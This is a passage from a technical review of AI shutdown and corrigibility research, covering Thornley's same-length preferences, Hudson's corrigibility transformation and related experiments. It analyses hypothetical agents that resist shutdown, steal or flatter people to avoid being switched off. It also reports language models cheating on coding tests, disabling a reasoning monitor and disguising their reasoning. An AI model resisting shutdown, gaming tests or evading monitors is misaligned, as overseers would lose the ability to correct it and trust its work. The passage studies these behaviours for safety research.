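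Nayebi's positive theorems avoid the problem more simply. In the games they cover, the original five utilities score every round, so there is nothing to rewire. That assumption is legitimate, but one could make the same assumption about a single reward function. The theorems show that a carefully chosen scalar objective can make an assistant wait. This result is useful, but it undermines the argument that scalar objectives can't be corrigible.

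### What the positive results take from earlier theory

The side-effect penalty adapts attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020. Their method gives an agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises actions that make it either more or less able to pursue any of those goals than doing nothing would. The penalty therefore applies both to breaking a vase, which leaves the agent unable to achieve goals that involve the vase, and to seizing resources, which lets it achieve many goals it couldn't before. The method is closely related to POWER, which averages what an agent could achieve over many goals.

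Nayebi extends this to an assistant that is unsure of the state. In the clearer formula of the workshop version, the penalty is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b_\varnothing}[u^{(i)}(S)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}[u^{(i)}(S)]\,\Big|$$

where the *u*<sup>(*i*)</sup> are *k* auxiliary scores, *b*′ is the assistant's belief about the state after its move, and *b*<sub>∅</sub> is what it would have believed after doing nothing. Suppose one score is 1 if the off switch works and another is 1 if the power is on. A move that lowers the chance of a working switch from 99% to 59% and leaves the power alone has a penalty of 0.4/2 = 0.2. The scores describe the next state, so they measure what anyone could still achieve only if the designer chooses them for that purpose. The proofs don't need any particular choice. They would work with another bounded penalty, so the design borrows from the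 2020 method but the theorems don't depend on it.

Nayebi uses Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, with messages added, but drops the original off-switch game's reason for deferring, which was that the human's decision is informative. Nayebi's assistant would wait even for someone who decided at random. This removes the paradox in which an assistant asks a better-informed human less often. But in the earlier example of legacy and modern code, always asking lowers the average payoff unless the assistant can tell the user which code it has.

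Two of the 2015 conditions hold mainly by construction. When the human says "off", the rules of the game turn the assistant off, so it never has a chance to disobey. Nayebi also defines the action of creating a new agent so that the new agent inherits all five utilities. This rules out the failure that utility indifference had with successors, but it doesn't show how to prevent that failure in a system that can write any software.

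The proof that people benefit needs Carey and Everitt's theorem that shutdown instructability guarantees non-negative expected utility. To apply it, Nayebi shows that the assistant is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense and assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is not harmful on average. Nayebi criticises the causal approach for assuming access to human utilities, but the vigilance assumption refers to the same utilities. Carey and Everitt required the agent to keep the human vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes vigilance.

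This matters because the assistant still optimises for its task. Once the other four terms are at their best values, it picks the permitted message with the best expected task result, given how the human will respond. It could choose true statements that persuade her and omit others. Nayebi recognises that a true message can leave out crucial information and relies on the side-effect penalty to prevent harm. Soares and colleagues had rejected this kind of penalty, comparing it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

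The theorem for many rounds also applies only to agents that heavily discount future rewards. It requires the advantage of behaving well in one round to exceed any possible difference in the total of all later rewards. For side effects, that advantage is less than α<sub>4</sub>. The other weights must be larger than α<sub>4</sub>, so the possible later difference is more than 9α<sub>4</sub>γ/(1 − γ). The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, meaning that the agent values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3, overlooking that a larger α<sub>4</sub> forces the three weights above it to grow too. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

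The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It applies only if the lowest expected task utility in any safe round is at least *B*, which is also the highest task utility possible. Every safe round would have to reach that maximum, so the bound allows no error in the learned utilities or the assistant's planning. The guarantee for a single round does allow for such errors, and the chance of a violation grows in proportion to them.

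Finally, Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof builds an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given program eventually stops, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. The same argument works for almost any behaviour, not just shutdown. Nayebi adds that repeated simulation makes checking practical over a fixed number of steps. But the proposed check passes any agent whose estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that violated corrigibility in 10% of runs would normally pass, even though the definition of a safe agent requires the probability of a violation to be zero.

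## Later designs that make shutdown not matter to the agent

Nayebi's assistant waits for the human because waiting earns a higher score than any gain on its task could. Two other recent designs try to remove the timing of shutdown from the agent's calculations, which was also the aim of utility indifference. Elliott Thornley's agents have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. Rubi Hudson's agents accept shutdown and receive the reward they would have expected from refusing it. Both designs are close enough to older constructions that results about those constructions predict some of the new designs' failures.

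### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley first proposed such agents in the essay that followed the three theorems. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the fullest account. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is what earlier sections called a history. The agent prefers some histories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two histories in which shutdown comes at different times.

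This lack of preference has to be a preferential gap, because a slight improvement to either option is enough to end indifference. Suppose the fact-finding agent from Thornley's Second Theorem has no preference between a short history with 4 facts and a long one with 2. If it is indifferent, it will choose a short history with 5 facts over the long one with 2. If it has a preferential gap, it can still lack a preference after the extra fact is added. Provided the agent prefers more facts to fewer when histories are equally long, complete preferences allow it to lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long histories, while preferential gaps allow it to lack one in all 36. An agent with gaps avoids the theorem by giving up completeness, whereas utility indifference avoids it by letting the ranking of two options depend on what else is available.

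Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. This raises the worry that the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

Thornley replies that a capable agent in the real world never chooses between definite lengths of time before shutdown, because whatever it does, it should assign some probability to shutdown at every possible time. In Thornley's example, a misaligned agent wants only to make paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it with effort that could have made one more paperclip.

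| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late. The only advantage of resisting is a better chance of a long history, which the agent doesn't prefer to a short one.

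Thornley makes the extra assumption that an agent with no preference between different times of shutdown will never give anything up to shift probability between them. Thornley calls this property Neutrality and defends the assumption with the example of a customer who is happy with any flavour of ice cream that a spinning wheel might pick. This customer has no reason to bribe the shop assistant to bias the wheel.

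Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting has some downside for the agent. Thornley argues that it almost always does, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power. One exception is when an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because that happens to be the best site. With several independent switches, most accidents of this kind would not prevent shutdown.

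### How to reward a coin toss

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whichever action pays best, so training one to choose at random takes an unusual reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed one that falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small game many times and can't remember earlier rounds. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

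$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a history of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a history of this length.

Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects the maximum for the length it picks, so that *c*/*m* = 1. The first round earns 1 either way. In the second round, repeating the length earns 0.9 to the power 0.5, or about 0.95, and switching earns about 1.05. Alternating would therefore earn more, but the agent doesn't know which length it picked last time. If it always picks the same length, it earns 1.95 over the two rounds. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it averages 2.00. The advantage of switching grows with repetition. After ten rounds of one length, picking it again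 earns 0.59 and switching earns 1.69.

Thornley and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under this reward picks every length with equal probability and then collects as much as it can in the time available. They score agents on both behaviors. "Neutrality" is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it runs from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (both equally likely). "Usefulness" is the fraction of coins the agent collects out of those it could reach in a history of the length it chose.

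In the first experiment, an agent moved around a grid containing coins for four steps, or eight if it stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time and took the best coin they could reach whether or not they pressed it. They learned to do this about as quickly as the other agents learned their behavior. The agents were very simple, and each was trained and tested in a single grid.

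The reward also requires knowing *m*, which designers won't know exactly for a real task. When Thornley and colleagues left *m* out and varied the value of one coin from a tenth to ten times that of the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5. A neutrality of 0.5 still allows a strong bias, because an 89:11 split has an entropy of 0.5 bits. They argue that even a biased random choice is enough, since an agent willing to leave its choice to chance would be foolish to give anything up to change the odds.

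### From one grid to language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested the networks on 200 grids built from designs they had never seen. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of such games and tested it on 1,000 more with larger coin values.

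| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The higher usefulness on new grids surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suggest that random choice keeps an agent from memorising its training examples, which would explain why the ordinary agents did better on the training grids.

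Because none of these scores measures shutdown resistance, Cullen and colleagues wrote 100 prompts in which influencing a human overseer would raise the model's expected reward but reduce oversight. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the retrained model 47%. A model choosing at random between two options would do so about 50% of the time, and the theory predicts 0%. The result therefore shows that the training changed the model's behaviour, but not that it made the model neutral in Thornley's sense.

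A later version of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, contains a better test. It used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 500 prompts with the structure of the paperclip example, where delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. Before training, the average probability of choosing to influence shutdown was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23, which are too far below 0.5 for random choice to explain. After training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on fewer than 1% of prompts, down from more than half.

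The models were still some way from never giving up score to influence when shutdown happened. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have raised the score at every length. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown at all, which is safer than the behaviour the theory requires but not the same. Each model was compared with itself before the extra training, so the results don't separate the effect of this reward from that of fine-tuning on similar prompts with a different reward.

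### What the agent gives up

An agent can have perfect usefulness in this sense and still collect fewer coins than an ordinary agent. Thorstad illustrates this with a two-coin game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time. If each coin is worth 1 and only one can be reached in two steps, the ordinary agent collects 2 and the neutral agent averages 1.5, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5.

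As Thorstad says, the loss in coins has no upper limit. As a share of the total, the loss can't exceed one half when there are two equally likely lengths, but it can with more than two. In the language-model tests, Llama-3.2-3B took the smaller coin 564 times out of 1,000. At that rate, with coins worth 2 and 4 as in the sample prompt, it would average 2.87 instead of 4.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they would be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they are jailed. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad calls the agent's lost performance a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting until there is better evidence that agents would resist shutdown.

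Cullen and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They concede that the total number of coins is closer to what people mean by usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent can get a high total only by always picking the longer history, which is the preference they want to remove. Thorstad acknowledges this and sees it as a compromise on competence.

Thornley has a more substantial reply, which is that the coin-tossing belongs to training. Since a deployed agent always chooses between options that leave every time of shutdown possible, it can follow a stronger rule called Neutrality+. It chooses option *X* over option *Y* whenever

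$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)\;>\;\sum_l u_l(Y_l)$$

where *X*<sub>l</sub> is what *X* leads to if shutdown comes after *l* steps, and *u*<sub>l</sub> is the agent's utility function for histories of that length. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. The agent behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step. Taking the dollar earns $1 whether shutdown is early or late, for a sum of $2. Investing earns nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late, for a sum of $3, so the agent invests. It can also protect itself from damage, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A rubbish-collecting robot will wait for a gap in the traffic, since being hit by a car would reduce what it achieves without changing when the signal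 comes.

Thornley also answers the charge of bad reasoning. The tax dodger makes a mistake because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long history over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But Thorstad's complaint also concerns the people the agent works for, who often do prefer that it keep running.

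Thornley's own example of recklessness illustrates this point more forcefully than the gridworld. An agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft. If it isn't shut down after that, it will earn another $100. The chance of avoiding shutdown is 99% after honest work and 1% after theft, so the expected totals are $100 and $3. The neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late.

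Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, which it will not resist, and retrain it to dislike stealing. This works for theft, which designers can penalise directly. It works less well when an action is bad only because it leads people to end a useful run early, since the agent has learned to ignore that consequence. Thorstad is therefore right that the design has a drawback. How serious it is depends on how often an agent's ordinary choices affect when people shut it down, which Cullen and colleagues leave for future work to measure.

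### An older rule from new premises

The agent's recklessness is an instance of Audere's theorem. Neutrality is Audere's weak indifference applied to the time of shutdown, so a neutral agent with transitive preferences can't also bet sensibly on when shutdown will come. Thornley acknowledges the recklessness and shows that neutral agents violate a standard axiom of expected utility, but doesn't cite Audere's post.

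Neutrality+ also has a close predecessor. It gives each possible shutdown time a fixed weight and uses ordinary conditional probabilities within each case. Arbital's asteroid example showed the weakness of such a rule: the agent can make the cases where the shutdown button isn't pressed look better than they are.

Thornley's agents do something similar. Suppose a money-making agent will see a coin toss. After tails, it will run for three steps and earn $2. After heads, it will probably be shut down before the third step, but it will earn $5 if it reaches that step. Before the toss, it can build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. The robot raises the overall chance of earning $5 from 10% to 40%, so average earnings in the cases with a late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33. Average earnings in the cases with an early shutdown stay at $2, so the agent builds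 the robot.

Thornley credits Soares and colleagues with identifying this problem and argues that it will rarely matter, because such arrangements use up resources. If the robot costs $1, the averages with it are $1 and $2.33, and the agent doesn't build it. This reply is fair when the arrangement is expensive and the gain is small. Taylor's causal indifference avoids the problem altogether, because it is based on what would happen if something outside the agent's control set the time of shutdown.

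Neutrality+ rederives the older fixed-weight rule, by the standard set out earlier. Thornley derives it from premises about preferences, and no step of the proof depends on the earlier work. The premises add to that work by connecting the rule to a property that designers can train and test.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts by giving the agent the power designers usually want to deny it. The agent may refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. Hudson then changes what the agent is rewarded for, in four steps:

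1. Split every action into a base action, such as taking a certain path, and a decision to accept or refuse updates.
2. Estimate how much total reward each base action would bring under the original goal if the agent refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses, and set its discount factor to 0 so that it ignores later payments.
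4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The new reward for base action *a* in state *s* is

$$R_C=Q_G(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\cdot[\text{accept}]$$

where *Q*<sub>G</sub> is the estimate from the second step and the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it doesn't.

In Hudson's example, an agent heads for a target. The direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a longer path passes a button that disables the requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the original goal has a discount factor of 0.9, and δ = 0.1. Suppose also that the direct path takes four steps, the detour takes six, and the tile triggers a request half the time. The direct path is then worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 to an agent that refuses shutdown and half that, 3.28, to one that accepts it. The detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31 to both.

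| Path and decision | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | **6.56** | 6.56 |
| Direct, accept | 3.28 | **6.66** |
| Button, refuse | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Button, accept | 5.31 | 5.41 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct path and refuses to shut down. If designers only banned refusal, it would make the detour to the button, because the detour would be worth 5.31 and the direct path 3.28. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct path and accepts shutdown. Any positive bonus would work, because every path gets the same bonus. The agent also has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one comes.

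Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't refer to what goal the agent has, and that the agent loses no performance before the first request. Suppose the agent can discover 50 facts now or 101 later, and people will almost certainly shut it down in between. A patient agent values waiting at nearly 101 facts, because it values its options as though it will refuse to shut down. It therefore waits and probably discovers nothing. Utility indifference leads to the same choice. This isn't a loss in the theorem's sense, because the theorem compares performance only up to the request.

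The transformation avoids two of the older failures. In the first, an agent with utility indifference built an arm to press its own button if a coin landed tails, because it gained by changing when presses happened. Hudson's agent values both results of the toss as though it will keep running, so it gains nothing from the arm. The second is Audere's bet, in which the agent stakes a million paperclips to win one if nobody presses the button. Hudson's agent would turn this down, because a press would lose the bet even if the agent refused to shut down. It would still accept the bet if the payout depended on whether it was running at the end of the year.

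The protection has gaps. The agent accepts updates only through channels that its designers have designated, and Hudson intends it to resist the rest. It may therefore resist an engineer who cuts the power in an emergency if nobody designated that as a channel. The design also doesn't rule out blocking a request when doing so loses the agent no utility, so Hudson advises making sure that disrupting any channel loses it at least a little.

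The basic transformation would let the earlier chatbot launch its copy that never stops, so Hudson extends it to cover successor agents. The extension adds a large penalty for creating agents that don't accept updates. It also lets the agent refuse updates on its successors' behalf, so that it loses nothing by making them correctable. This assumes that designers can list the actions that create uncorrectable agents.

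### Testing the transformation

In Hudson's first gridworld, the agent could disable two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which was a designated channel. It was meant to disable the other kind and accept shutdown from the designated one. Agents with the transformed goal often did this. Agents with an ordinary reward, a small or large bonus for updates, or a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did.

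The second gridworld rewarded the agent for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large bonus for updates did about as well. With the bonus, the agent sometimes ignored ripe fruit next to it and went looking for supervised fruit to get updated.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat.

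| | Told to pass the tests | Also told it can disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models went on cheating, as expected if the transformation leaves the original goal intact. But the prompt only described the new goal to them, and they were not trained on the new reward, so the gridworlds are better evidence for the reward itself. The experiment also had no condition in which the prompt simply told the models to leave the monitor alone. That instruction might have worked as well, since clearer instructions had removed all shutdown resistance in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's maths test.

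### The older constructions beside the new ones

Koen Holtman developed a method based on utility indifference in two papers, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). The method adds a balancing term to the agent's utility function that cancels the expected effect of an update to its goal. Thornley and colleagues list it with Armstrong's correction terms.

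Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies learning agents whose chosen actions people may change before they take effect. As Gunter and colleagues point out, shutting the agent down could be one such change. Langlois and Everitt found that some common learning algorithms ignore these changes while others learn to avoid them, depending on which action they credit with the result. Suppose going outside is worth 10 to a robot and staying in is worth 6, but people stop half its attempts to go out, and each stopped attempt is worth 0. If the robot credits each result to the action it chose, going out looks worth 5, so it stays in. If it credits the result to the action carried out, going out still looks worth 10, so it keeps trying to go out.

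Everitt's 2019 doctoral thesis discusses counterfactual rewards, which are based on a situation the agent's behaviour did not shape. For example, the agent could be rewarded according to the feedback people would have given if it had followed a safe default policy. It then gains nothing by manipulating the feedback it actually gets.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What the agent can ignore |
|---|---|---|
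| Holtman's balancing term | The agent's expected utility, whether or not an update comes | Gains and losses from updates |
| Learners that disregard modified actions | The value of an action as if people had let it happen | Human overrides |
| Counterfactual rewards | The source of the reward, as it would be without the agent's influence | Its effect on that source |
| Same-length preferences | The weight on each time of shutdown | Its effect on the chance of each |
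| Corrigibility transformation | The refusal of updates, when valuing actions | Whether an update will take effect |

Hudson's design improves on Holtman's. According to Hudson, Holtman's balancing term works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals, while Hudson's transformation also works for an agent that knows it exists. Both designs lead the agent to plan as though no update will take effect, so Hudson's improvement doesn't help when people are about to shut the agent down.

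Hudson independently repeats part of Langlois and Everitt's analysis, without citing their paper. Hudson shows that the chance of an override in the middle of an action doesn't change which actions are best. Some of Langlois and Everitt's learners have this property because of how they assign credit. Hudson builds it into the agent's goal, so it no longer depends on the choice of algorithm.

Hudson cites Everitt's thesis for the idea of using counterfactual predictions to avoid reward hacking, but doesn't cite Farquhar and colleagues' work on path-specific objectives, which is closer to Hudson's design. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its actions as though a delicate variable had its default value. Hudson's reward has the same form if the delicate variable is the update and its default value is "refused". The main practical obstacle in 2022 was estimating what would happen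 by default. Hudson avoids this problem by making refusal a real option, so the agent can learn from experience what refusing leads to. The transformation is therefore a rederivation with a useful addition. It also resembles MONA in using a short-sighted agent, but it replaces the overseer's approval with the agent's own predictions.

Hudson claims to meet only one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions for safe shutdown, obedience, and leaves the other two, vigilance and caution, to the original goal. For example, the transformed goal would not discourage the flattering chatbot, because its flattery prevents shutdown requests only as a side effect. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown unintentionally and suggests adding methods that make the agent more conservative.

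Hudson argues that Thornley's same-length preferences can reduce performance and don't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were guaranteed. Thornley discusses a case of this kind, in which the paperclip agent would take surviving after it resists shutdown as a sign that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips if shutdown is early and 10 if it is late, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3, so under Neutrality+ with equal weights the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after only a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would resist as feebly as it could. In the example, this raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. Such resistance is ineffective, but the reply depends on the agent drawing that inference.

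In a footnote, Thornley discusses Holtman's and Armstrong's agents together and objects that both behave as if certain they won't be shut down. They therefore don't protect their ability to respond to shutdown commands, and they start projects that are unlikely to produce results before shutdown. Designers can instead give a neutral agent any fixed weights they like. With a weight of 0.9 on early shutdown, it would take the 50 facts now, since waiting would be worth only 0.1 × 101 = 10.1. The weights don't adjust if shutdown becomes less likely. The objection about protecting the shutdown mechanism may be unfair to Holtman, whose 2019 abstract reports that the agents gain an incentive to protect key parts of it.

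This line of research hardly mentions the causal work. Thornley cites Carey and Everitt once, in a footnote, and doesn't cite *Agent Incentives* or Langlois and Everitt. Thornley and colleagues (2024) and Cullen and colleagues list Holtman among earlier proposals but cite none of the papers on causal incentives. Those papers would have supplied the distinction between conditioning on a time of shutdown and intervening to set it, which separates Neutrality+ from a rule that gives the agent no reason to build the robot. They wouldn't have changed the training results.
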